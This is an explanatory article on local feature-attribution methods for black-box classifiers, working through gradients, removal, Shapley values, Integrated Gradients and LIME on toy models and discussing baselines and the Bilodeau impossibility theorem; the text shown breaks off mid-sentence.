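# Explaining single predictions of black-box classifiers: what an importance vector can and cannot tell a user

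## Explaining one prediction instead of the whole model

An importance vector explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to that prediction. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a message or the entries in a patient's record. Researchers usually call these vectors feature attributions, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) counts them among the most common explanations computed for a model after training.

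The models here are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for a message. Many classifiers compute a probability for each class and pick the class with the highest. For example, a model might give a patient a probability of 0.8 for flu and 0.2 for no flu. An input's features are the measurements that make it up, such as the patient's temperature or the brightness of a pixel. An input with n features is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each belonging to a class.

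A person can trace how some classifiers get from the features to the class. A small decision tree, for example, is a short series of yes-or-no questions, and the answers explain the result. But *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that a single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, far more than a person can follow. A classifier is a black box to a user who cannot follow how it works, so a network can be a black box even to an engineer who has all its weights.

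A global explanation describes which features matter to a model overall. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature across a data set, so that each patient gets another patient's temperature, and measures how much the model's error grows. Repeating this for every feature gives a ranking for the whole model. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the model classified this patient as having flu. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) stresses that features important to the model overall may not matter for a given prediction, and vice versa. A blood marker that settles the diagnosis for one patient in a thousand may be the whole explanation for that patient, but it will barely register in a global ranking because shuffling it changes almost nothing for the other 999.

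### The gradient of the class probability

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, described decision trees as the only existing method that could explain single predictions, and proposed a procedure for any classifier. The journal version, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), tidies the wording and keeps the method. Take a classifier with two classes, and let p(x) be the probability it gives to the positive class for an input x. The explanation vector of a particular input x₀ is the gradient of p at that input:

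η(x₀) = ∇p(x₀) = (∂p/∂x₁, ∂p/∂x₂, …, ∂p/∂xₙ), with x = x₀ in every entry.

Each entry in the vector is the rate at which the probability of the positive class changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A small increase in the feature raises this probability if the entry is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative. The absolute value gives the strength of the effect. The vector points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest, and the reversed vector points towards the other class.

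Suppose a flu classifier has two features, the patient's temperature in degrees above 37 (a) and the number of days since symptoms began (b). It computes a score z = 2a − b and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient is then p(1 − p) times (2, −1). A patient at 38 degrees two days after symptoms began has a score of 0, a probability of 0.5 and a gradient of (0.5, −0.25), so a tenth of a degree more would add about 0.05 to the probability. Another patient, at 40 degrees one day after symptoms began, has a score of 5, a probability of 0.993 and a gradient of roughly (0.013, −0.007).

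The entry for temperature is almost forty times smaller for the second patient, although the fever raised that patient's probability more. With a temperature of 37, the second patient's probability would have been 0.27 and the first patient's 0.12, so the fever added 0.72 for the second patient and 0.38 for the first. The gradient measures how steep the probability curve is at the patient's own values, not how much the fever raised the probability. The curve is nearly flat close to 1, so the second patient's entry is small.

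The size of an entry also depends on the feature's units. In Fahrenheit the temperature entries would shrink by a factor of 1.8, because a Fahrenheit degree is a smaller step. Entries for different features are comparable only on a common scale. In the flower experiment below, Baehrens and colleagues rescaled every feature by its mean and variance before training.

For problems with more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class. A positive entry therefore means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely. The reversed sign is harmless as long as the reader knows about it.

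### A triangle and three irises

The first example from Baehrens and colleagues has only two features, so it can be plotted. Positive points fill a right-angled triangle, and negative points surround it. The classifier is a Gaussian process, which computes the probability for a new point from its similarity to the training points. The gradient of that probability has an exact formula. Over the whole data set, the two features are equally important, and they accept that as the correct global answer.

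How much each feature matters for a single prediction depends on where the point lies. Along each of the two shorter edges, the class depends almost entirely on one feature, because changing that feature crosses the edge while changing the other moves along it. Someone who relied on the global tie between the features would therefore be wrong about nearly every point there. Along the hypotenuse and at the corners, both features matter. The vectors are long near the border, where the probability changes quickly, and short away from it.

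The second example uses a classic data set of 150 iris flowers from three species, *setosa*, *versicolor* and *virginica*. The features are the length and width of the petals and of the sepals, the leaf-like parts beneath them. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 of the flowers to distinguish *versicolor* from the other two species, and tested it on the other 50. It classifies each flower by the classes of the four most similar training flowers, and it got 4 of the test flowers wrong.

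A classifier of this kind outputs only a label, which is constant within a region and jumps at the border, so it has no useful gradient. Baehrens and colleagues therefore approximated the classifier with a smooth stand-in. They put a bell-shaped bump on every training flower and gave the bump the class that the original classifier assigns to that flower. At any point, the stand-in's probability for a class is that class's share of the total height of the bumps. They chose the bump width that made the stand-in match the classifier best, with an error of 3%, and then took the stand-in's gradient.

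Petal length and petal width together mattered most, and the vectors for the two species other than *versicolor* pointed in opposite directions. The petals of a *setosa* are too small for a *versicolor*, and those of a *virginica* are too large. The raw measurements show the same pattern. The first *setosa* in the data set has a petal of 1.4 by 0.2 centimetres, the first *versicolor* 4.7 by 1.4, and the first *virginica* 6.0 by 2.5.

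A global ranking would correctly put petal size at the top, but it would not show whether a particular flower's petals are too large or too small for the class. Averaging the signed entries over all the flowers would be worse, since positive and negative entries offset one another and could make the most important features seem unimportant. Baehrens and colleagues mention this cancellation as one reason to look at single cases.

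The two examples are modest evidence. They are good illustrations because anyone can see the right answer by looking at the data, but neither involved a user who had to use the vector. The paper's larger application, to the toxicity of chemicals, at least allowed a comparison with what chemists already knew.

### Where the gradient gives out

Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge their method's weaknesses, the plainest being that the importance vector can be all zeros. In their example, three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other, so only horizontal position matters. The classifier is surest at the centre of the middle cluster, where the probability of that cluster's class peaks. The slope at a peak is zero, so the vector there gives no importance to horizontal position, even though it is the one feature that decides the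 class.

In this case, second derivatives show that the horizontal axis is the one that matters, but they don't give a direction along it, because moving to either side makes the middle class less likely. Where the probability is flat over a whole region, the second derivatives are also zero, and Baehrens and colleagues concede that their method then gives no meaningful explanation.

For classifiers that need a stand-in, wider bumps can fill the flat regions with arrows, but the stand-in then follows the original model less closely. An experiment in the paper's appendix shows this for a support vector machine, another classifier that need not output probabilities. The stand-in followed the support vector machine most closely with very narrow bumps, of width 0.00069, but it gave zero vectors everywhere except near the borders. At a width of 0.1, the arrows inside the regions pointed towards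 the other class, as a user would hope. At 1.0, some of them pointed the wrong way. So the setting that Baehrens and colleagues recommend in practice does not give the most faithful explanation, meaning the one that most accurately reflects what the model computes. Inside a region, the user sees an arrow that comes from the stand-in, even though the model itself is flat there.

The direction can also mislead far from the training data. A Gaussian process's predicted probability returns to 0.5 far from any training examples. If a point near the edge of the data is classified as negative, the probability may therefore rise fastest in a direction that leads away from the data. In one corner of the triangle figure, the arrows do point away from the triangle. They are too short to see at their true length, but when all the arrows are drawn at equal length, they look as strong as the others.

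A single outlier can also distort the model around it, and the distortion affects the derivative more than the prediction. Baehrens and colleagues suggest reducing this effect by averaging the gradients over a small neighbourhood. But they rightly attribute the problem to the model, since the vector describes the model, which may not have captured the real situation. When they fitted a linear model to the triangle, the model missed the shape and the vectors reproduced the mistake.

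### From vectors to heatmaps

A photograph has hundreds of thousands of features, compared with four for an iris, so its importance vector is too long to read as a list. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the same idea to a deep image network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and drew the result as a picture. They cite Baehrens and colleagues for a similar earlier technique.

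The argument starts from a model in which a class's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. No single weighted sum approximates a deep network's score across all images, but one does for images close to a given image. The weights in that approximation are the entries of the gradient, which standard software computes in a single backward pass through the network. The pixels with large entries are those that need the least change to affect the score the most.

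Simonyan and colleagues' vector differs from the 2009 one in two ways. First, they differentiate the class score, the number the network computes just before it converts scores into probabilities. In the toy flu model, the score is z and its gradient is (2, −1) for both patients, so the conversion to a probability no longer shrinks the vector for the confident case. (A deep network's score can still go flat for other reasons.) Second, they discard the sign. Each pixel has three colour values and hence three entries in the vector, and the map keeps only the largest absolute value. A bright spot on the heatmap marks a pixel to which the score is sensitive, but it doesn't show whether more red or more blue there would raise or lower the score.

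Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object. To check, they used the heatmaps as seeds for a program that separates objects from backgrounds by colour, drew a box around the result and entered a public contest in locating objects. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had learned from images with the objects' positions marked and their network had not. The result is good evidence that large gradients tend to fall on or near the object. It is weaker evidence about what the network's classification depended on, since a map can cover the dog in a photograph even when something else determined the classification.

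In practice the maps are often hard to read. *Saliency Maps*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, applies the plain gradient to a well-known image network, using three photographs. The map for a greyhound highlights the dog but also some areas around a book beside it. Molnar finds little more than a blur in the maps for a bowl of soup and for an octopus that the network classified as an eel with a probability of 70%. There is also no correct map to compare them with. Researchers still use the method, though. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) includes the plain gradient in a comparison of explanations of language models, with pieces of text in place of pixels.

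### Six questions about a prediction

For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM and drew up a bank of questions that users ask about AI products. They then matched types of explanation to types of question. They matched local feature importance, which includes heatmaps, only to "why" questions, such as "why did this case get this prediction?" They matched other questions, such as "what if", to methods that show how the output responds to changes in the input. The gradient fits this scheme badly because it measures only such a response. The problem seems to be that "why" can cover several questions with different answers.

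Some users confuse a feature's contribution to a prediction with the effect of changing that feature. In the interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants saw how much each feature had contributed and mostly read the ranking correctly, but four of them also used the sign and size of a contribution to judge which way to change the feature. That inference can be wrong. For example, suppose an iris is on the border between *versicolor* and *virginica*. Compared with the tiny petals of a *setosa*, its petals raise the probability of *versicolor* from about zero to about one half, which is a large positive contribution, but slightly larger petals would lower that probability.

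It helps, then, to keep six questions apart.

1. Would a small change in this feature move the output? The gradient answers this by definition, for the given model at the given input. The word "small" is essential, because the slope may be quite different a short distance away.

2. How much did the feature contribute, relative to a reference case? Here the user needs a baseline, the input that stands for "without this feature's influence". It might be an average patient or a blurred copy of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that every method that divides a prediction among its features relies on such a reference, openly or not. A different baseline can give a different answer for the same flower.

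3. Does the model use the feature at all? An applicant for a loan may care less about the size of an effect than about whether her postcode plays any part. If the exact gradient has a non-zero entry for the postcode, the output does depend on it at that point. A zero settles much less, as the middle cluster shows.

4. What change would flip the decision? A direction is not yet a distance. Baehrens and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits step by step along the explanation vector, without recomputing it on the way. Some twos became eights, while some eights never became twos. People also have limits on what they can alter, and a change that a person could actually make and that would alter the decision is called recourse. One of the designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. If the cause is the weather, its users can do nothing;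 if it is something minor, a phone call may be enough.

5. How will the model treat other inputs? The triangle is a warning against reading this off a single vector, since a neighbour round the corner can have a different explanation. Participants in the study behind *Explanation Navigator* did it anyway, and assumed that a trend they had seen for one applicant would hold for the rest.

6. Should I trust this prediction? Ribeiro and colleagues separate trust in a prediction, enough to act on it, from trust in a model, enough to deploy it. They picture a doctor who sees that sneezing and a headache counted towards flu and the absence of fatigue against it, and who accepts or rejects the prediction in the light of medical knowledge. The knowledge is indispensable here. Baehrens and colleagues note that their vector accounts for the label the classifier assigned, however large the classifier's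 error, so a wrong diagnosis comes with an explanation just as a right one does.

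## How importance vectors are computed, and why methods disagree

A model with three features is enough to make the common methods disagree. Call the features a, b and c, and let the score be

f(a, b, c) = min(a, 1) + b·c².

The first term rises with a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. The second multiplies b by the square of c, so neither b nor c has any effect when the other is zero. The input to explain is (2, 1, 3), which has a score of 1 + 1·9 = 10. Most of the methods also need a baseline, which is initially (0, 0, 0), with a score of 0.

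### Slopes at the input

The input gradient is the quickest vector to compute. At (2, 1, 3) its entries are:

- ∂f/∂a = 0, because a = 2 lies beyond the point where min(a, 1) goes flat
- ∂f/∂b = c² = 9
- ∂f/∂c = 2bc = 6

The vector is (0, 9, 6), and it describes only the effects of small changes. The zero for a is correct for such changes, even though setting a to 0 would lower the score from 10 to 9.

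*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function of a to argue that the gradient does not measure contribution. The paper writes it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is a common building block of neural networks. The output rises from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 1 at an input of 2, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the only feature that changed gets an importance of 0. The paper proposes a minimum requirement called sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero number.

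Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which gives (2·0, 1·9, 3·6) = (0, 9, 18).

The idea of multiplying a feature's slope by its value comes from linear models, where weight times value is exactly what a feature adds to the score. In a curved model, the product is how much the score would drop if the feature went to zero and the slope stayed the same throughout. For c, this is 18, which is more than the whole score, because the real slope shrinks as c decreases.

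SmoothGrad is one of two other gradient methods common for images. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results, because a deep network's gradient can change sharply over tiny distances. *Saliency Maps* uses 50 copies, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every feature would give about (0.02, 9.25, 6). Feature a gets a little credit from the few copies in which it falls below 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, but only if the gradients keep their signs, which many heatmaps drop.

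Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose layers turn an image into "feature maps", grids of numbers that show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. It takes the maps from the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average slope of the class score with respect to that map, adds them up, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. The resulting heatmap is coarse and shows only regions that count in favour of the class. It can also differ completely from the plain gradient. For example, on Molnar's greyhound photograph, Grad-CAM highlights only the book beside the dog.

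### Removing one feature at a time

A more direct approach is to take a feature away and see what happens. Replace it with its baseline value, leave the rest alone and record the drop:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by the baseline value).

Here f(0, 1, 3) = 9, f(2, 0, 3) = 1 and f(2, 1, 0) = 1, so the vector is (1, 9, 9). For images, the usual version slides a patch of a fixed colour across the picture and records the change in the score at each position. The method requires only the model's outputs, not a gradient.

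Each number correctly gives how much the score would fall if that feature alone went back to its baseline value. But the numbers add up to 19 for a score of 10, because b and c each get full credit for a product that needs both. The same method can also undercount. If the score were max(b, c) with both features at 1, removing either one would change nothing, because the other would keep the score at 1. Both would get zero, and the vector would not show where the score came from.

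### Dividing the score between the features

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both avoid this by dividing one fixed total, the input's score minus the baseline's.

Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group of players. In the version for features, start at the baseline, switch the features to their input values one after another, and note how much each switch adds to the score. Then average over every possible order. As a formula, with n features in a set N:

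φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S of features that leave out i.

Here v(S) is the score when the features in S have their input values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) names this version Baseline Shapley, to distinguish it from several others.

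A feature's importance can be defined as the amount it adds to the score on average when the features are switched in random order. Three features have six possible orders. Switching a from 0 to 2 adds 1 in all of them. Whichever of b and c is switched first adds nothing, and the other then adds 9. Each comes second in three of the six orders, so the averages for a, b and c are (1, 4.5, 4.5), which add up to 10. Computing these averages exactly requires a score for every subset of features, which means eight scores for this model and over a million for a model with 20 features. In practice, software samples the orders or, for models made of decision trees, uses a faster method that is still exact.

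Integrated Gradients moves all the features together. It follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the slopes along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the example the line runs through the points (2t, t, 3t), as t goes from 0 to 1.

- For a, the slope is 1 until t = ½ and 0 afterwards. The average is ½, and 2·½ = 1.
- For b, the slope is (3t)² = 9t². The average is 3, and 1·3 = 3.
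- For c, the slope is 2·t·3t = 6t². The average is 2, and 3·2 = 6.

The vector is (1, 3, 6), which also adds up to 10. Each entry is how much of the rise came through that feature while all the features grew in proportion. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 gradients are enough to approximate the integral. With a zero baseline and one gradient, taken at the input, the method becomes gradient times input.

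Integrated Gradients gives c twice as much as b because the second term can be written as b·c·c, and the method divides the 9 equally among the three factors, two of which are c. The Shapley calculation gives b and c the same amount because it only uses c fully off or fully on, so the square makes no difference. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) derived general formulas for this kind of term in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, and these give the same numbers. The paper also shows that the two methods agree on any smooth model that adds up the effects of single features, and on plain products such as b·c.

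Feng and colleagues then trained neural networks on 10,000 simulated cases from each of two invented formulas, and found the differences between the two methods "not excessively big". The formulas had at most eight features, so this is weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example using min(x₁, x₂), with a zero baseline and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values divide it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

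### What a missing feature means

The Shapley formula does not specify v(S). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which gave the best-known software for these values its name. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output over all cases that share the input's values for the features in S, instead of using a single baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given v, Shapley values are the only additive explanation with three properties: the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

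Under this definition, a feature the model never reads can still get importance if it is correlated with one the model does read. Suppose a loan model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and never reads the postcode. Half the applicants have high incomes, and in the data you can always tell from an applicant's postcode whether their income is high. For an applicant with a high income, the average output is 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 when either is known. Each feature therefore adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, and averaging over the two orders gives each 0.25. An applicant who used this vector to check whether her postcode played any part would wrongly conclude that it did.

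Lundberg and Lee's practical estimators mostly assume that the features are independent, and fill in missing values without regard to the known ones. The postcode then correctly gets an importance of zero. However, the model has to score applicants with a high income and a poor postcode, who do not exist in the data, and its output for such inputs can be arbitrary. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers still disagree about the independent version, with some recommending it for almost every use and others rejecting it for risk management because of these impossible cases.

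### Completeness, linearity and what they leave open

Completeness is the property that the numbers add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats this property as what gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning. In this example the difference is 10 points, so an attribution of 3 accounts for 3 of them. The removal method gives b a score of 9, but that is not a share of the 10 points, because the three removal scores add up to 19.

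Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its importance vector is the same weighted sum of theirs:

φ(αf + βg) = α·φ(f) + β·φ(g).

If we also require that a feature with no effect on the output gets zero, the three properties determine part of the vector in the example. By linearity, we can compute separate vectors for min(a, 1) and b·c² and add them. Only a affects the first term, so a must get all of its value, which is 1. Only b and c affect the second, so they must share its value, which is 9. Any method with the three properties therefore gives a vector of the form (1, s, 9 − s). The properties don't determine s, and the two methods give different values for it, 3 and 4.5.

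Integrated Gradients is one of many methods that add up slopes along a single path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The proof does not rule out Shapley values, because they average over several paths. It is therefore a reason to choose Integrated Gradients over other single-path methods, but not a reason to choose a single-path method in the first place.

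A more recent result concerns every method with these properties. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, start from the tangent to a smooth model at the input, which is a weighted sum of the features. The three properties leave only one possible vector for a weighted sum: each slope times the feature's distance from the baseline. By linearity, the vector for the full model is then

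φ(x, f) = ∇f(x) · (x − x′), feature by feature, + φ(x, R),

where R is the part of the model that the tangent misses. With a zero baseline, the first part is gradient times input. To bound the second part, they assume that all features lie between 0 and 1 and that a small change in the model's outputs changes the vector only a little. The size of φ(x, R) is then at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M the model's greatest curvature and L the method's sensitivity to changes in the model. (Integrated Gradients does not meet the second assumption, because a ripple of tiny height can still be steep. But it stays near gradient times input for a simpler reason: where curvature is low, the slopes along the path cannot drift far from the slope at the input.)

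How close the attributions are to the tangent part depends on the model's curvature. For b·c², the tangent part is (9, 18), while the two complete methods give (3, 6) and (4.5, 4.5), which are not close to it. The bound also grows with the number of features, so it is too loose to be informative for a photograph unless the model is almost linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau treat the result as a reason to doubt the properties, because gradient times input has known faults, such as a tendency to trace edges in an image, and they suspect that methods with these properties inherit those faults. They would keep only linearity of the three.

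### LIME's local fit

Ribeiro and colleagues took a different route with LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It fits a simple model to the black box's outputs around one input and reports the simple model's coefficients. The steps are:

1. Describe the input by features that are on or off, such as words that are present or removed, or patches of an image that are visible or greyed out.
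2. Switch random selections of them off and record the model's output each time.
3. Give each of these samples a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, usually exp(−D²/σ²). The width σ determines how large the neighbourhood is.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the on/off features by minimising the weighted squared error. Its coefficients are the importance vector, often with a limit on how many may be non-zero.

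The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier. It fits the weighted sum that best approximates the model near this input, so the result depends on how "near" is defined.

In the example, let "off" mean the baseline value and let D² be the number of features that are off. The model then outputs 1 if a is on, plus 9 if b and c are both on. Fitting all eight combinations gives the coefficients

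(1, 9p, 9p), with p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)).

Switching b on adds 9 when c is on and nothing when c is off, and p is the share of the weight on combinations with c on. The vector is (1, 8.84, 8.84) with σ = 0.5, (1, 6.58, 6.58) with σ = 1, and (1, 5.06, 5.06) with σ = 2. It approaches the removal vector, (1, 9, 9), as the neighbourhood becomes very narrow, and the Shapley vector, (1, 4.5, 4.5), as it becomes very wide. The match with the Shapley vector is partly luck, because no more than two features interact here. For a product of three on/off features, the widest fit would give each feature a quarter of the product, while Shapley values would give each a third.

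Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make LIME's fit always return Shapley values. For three features, the six combinations with some features on and others off get equal weight, and the fit must be exact when all features are on and when all are off. Otherwise, LIME's coefficients need not add up to any particular total.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) explains how the public software handles data in tables. By default, it divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data, and counts a feature as "on" when a sample falls into the same bin as the input. The samples come from all the bins, not from around the input. With enough samples, the coefficients depend on the input only through its bins, so two patients whose values all fall into the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model gives them different probabilities.

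The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and nobody seems to have a good argument for it. In *LIME*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, he shows a one-feature model where the feature's effect on the same prediction is positive, negative or zero, depending on which of three widths is used. He calls the choice of neighbourhood the method's biggest problem and can only advise trying several. Making the neighbourhood as small as possible does not help. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that the fit can degenerate as the width goes to zero, because hardly any samples keep enough weight to influence it. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) finds that at moderate widths the coefficients roughly follow the model's slopes. But the width also changes their size, and the paper advises against reading much into the exact values.

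### Moving the baseline

Now leave the model and the input alone and move the baseline to (1, 1, 1), which has a score of 1 + 1 = 2. There are 8 points left to divide. For Integrated Gradients, the path runs through (1 + t, 1, 1 + 2t):

- a has a slope of 0 all the way, because it starts at 1, where the first term is already flat.
- b covers a distance of 1 − 1 = 0, so its slope gets multiplied by zero.
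- c has a slope of 2(1 + 2t), with an average of 4, and 2·4 = 8.

The Shapley calculation gives the same vector, (0, 0, 8). Changing a from 1 to 2 never adds anything, b keeps the same value, and changing c adds 9 − 1 = 8 in any order.

| Method | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (0, 9, 6) | (0, 9, 6) |
| Gradient times distance from baseline | (0, 9, 18) | (0, 0, 12) |
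| Removal | (1, 9, 9) | (0, 0, 8) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 3, 6) | (0, 0, 8) |
| Shapley values | (1, 4.5, 4.5) | (0, 0, 8) |
| LIME with σ = 1 | (1, 6.58, 6.58) | (0, 0, 8) |

The input and the baseline have the same b, so b gets a zero because it cannot explain any of the difference between their scores. The score still depends on b, with a gradient of 9. Setting b to 0 would cut the score from 10 to 1, and setting it to 2 would raise it to 19. The zero is correct as an account of what made this case different from the reference case, but it doesn't show what would happen if b changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a far more general version of this gap for methods that are complete and linear.

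The same thing happens with ordinary baselines. If the reference is the average applicant, someone with an average income gets a zero for income however heavily the model relies on it. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a completely black picture because it contains no object. But a black pixel then matches its baseline and gets no credit, even when it is part of the object, such as a black dog. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred copy or an average image.

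Another remedy is to average over many baselines. With the two baselines above weighted equally, Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 1.5, 7) and Shapley values give (0.5, 2.25, 6.25). Both add up to 9, the input's score minus the average baseline score. The importance of b is now nonzero again, but its size depends on how many of the baselines share b's value.

### What a report should disclose

Such disagreement is common outside toy models. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean the same ranking of features. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the way of generating altered inputs, and the rule by which some methods pass credit back through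 a network's layers. They use these choices to derive a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes an importance vector.

An importance vector depends on which output is being explained as well as on the baseline, though the choice of output is easy to overlook. Suppose we convert the score of 10 into a probability in the same way as the flu model's score. The baseline (0, 0, 0) then has a probability of 0.5, and the input has a probability of almost exactly 1. Integrated Gradients for the probability gives roughly (0.21, 0.10, 0.20). Feature a, which accounted for a tenth of the score, now has the largest value. This is because most of the rise in probability happens early on the path, while a is growing but before b·c² increases sharply. A bar chart labelled "Integrated Gradients, zero baseline" could show the vector for either the score or the probability.

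The remaining items on the method cover what counts as a feature, how absent features get their values, the path or sampling scheme, the properties the method guarantees, and the number of steps or samples with their random seeds. A report should also mention whether the display drops signs or cuts off small values. The last three items, on evidence, are checks that the vector depends on the trained model, a measure of its accuracy or stability, and known weaknesses in the given setting. Sarpong and Commey fill in the list for a made-up image study to show how short it can be. The output is the score for the predicted class before it is converted to a probability, the baseline is the same image with a 30-pixel blur, and the path is a straight line with 200 steps, which keeps the error below 1% relative to a run with 2,000 steps.

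They go a little too far in concluding that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only as far as the methods share these choices. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ in how they get from the baseline to the input, but from the same baseline the two methods agree on every smooth model without interactions. If they disagree on a smooth model, as they do on b·c², the model must contain interactions between features.

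The proposed checklist is not yet a standard. It would let another researcher reproduce a vector, which many published heatmaps do not allow. But its ten items do not include the question the reader wants answered.

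## Proofs: what can be inferred about a model from the vector

An importance vector reduces a model to a short list of numbers, so many models share the same vector. If two of them behave in opposite ways near the input, a user cannot tell from the vector which behaviour to expect. Recent proofs show which methods have this problem and what else a user would have to know about the model to rule it out.

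### Two models with the same vector

Take models with a single feature x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model f is a straight line, f(x) = x. Model g rises to a peak halfway and then falls:

g(x) = 4x for x ≤ ½, and g(x) = 3 − 2x for x > ½.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because each has only one feature, a complete method must give that feature an importance of +1 in both. Integrated Gradients does this by averaging the slope along the path from the baseline to the input. The slope of f is 1 throughout, while the slope of g is 4 on the first half of the path and −2 on the second, which also averages to 1.

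If x rises from 1 to 1.1, the output of f rises to 1.1 and the output of g drops to 0.8. A user who takes +1 to mean that increasing x raises the output is right about f but wrong about g.

No rule for reading the vector does better than a fair coin toss, averaged over f and g. Suppose a user follows a rule, possibly a randomized one, and answers "raises" with probability q whenever the vector is +1. The user is right about f with probability q and about g with probability 1 − q, and these add up to 1 for any q. A user who ignores the vector and tosses a fair coin is right about each model with probability 1/2, so the sum is also 1.

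### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version by treating the user as someone who runs a hypothesis test. The user has two competing hypotheses about the model near the input, such as "a small increase in this feature raises the output" and "a small increase lowers it". A test is any rule that turns the vector into a verdict. Its specificity is the probability of a correct verdict when the first hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of a correct verdict when the second is true, in both cases for the least favourable model. A perfect test scores 1 on both. For any complete and linear method, the theorem gives

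specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which a coin toss already achieves.

The theorem requires two conditions. First, the set of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour farther away. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. Second, the baseline must reach outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

A model that simply adds up one function per feature shows where the conditions come in. For such a model, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give feature j the amount

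φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − (average of fⱼ over the baseline).

This formula depends on fⱼ only through its value at the input and its average over the baseline. So we can change fⱼ near the input however we like, as long as its value at the input stays the same. If this changes the average, we adjust fⱼ farther away to restore it. The vector is then unchanged, although the answer to the user's question may have reversed. We don't need to change the functions for the other features, because linearity lets the method treat each function separately.

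The +1 is still a correct account of the difference between the input and the baseline, for both f and g. The theorem concerns users who want to know something else, and Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to local behaviour, recourse and the search for shortcut features.

The theorem is about what users cannot infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, but it is easy to misquote. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients has both properties.

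*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes the theorem correctly and proposes an attribution method for large models whose scores deliberately don't add up to the prediction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. That alone doesn't guarantee anything about the method, because a useless method that gave every feature a score of 1 would also be incomplete.

### Where inference does work

The gradient tells f and g apart at once, since their slopes at the input are 1 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does settle how the model responds to changes that are small enough. How small depends on the curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. If the slope at the input is s and the curvature is never more than M, then changing the feature by h changes the output by

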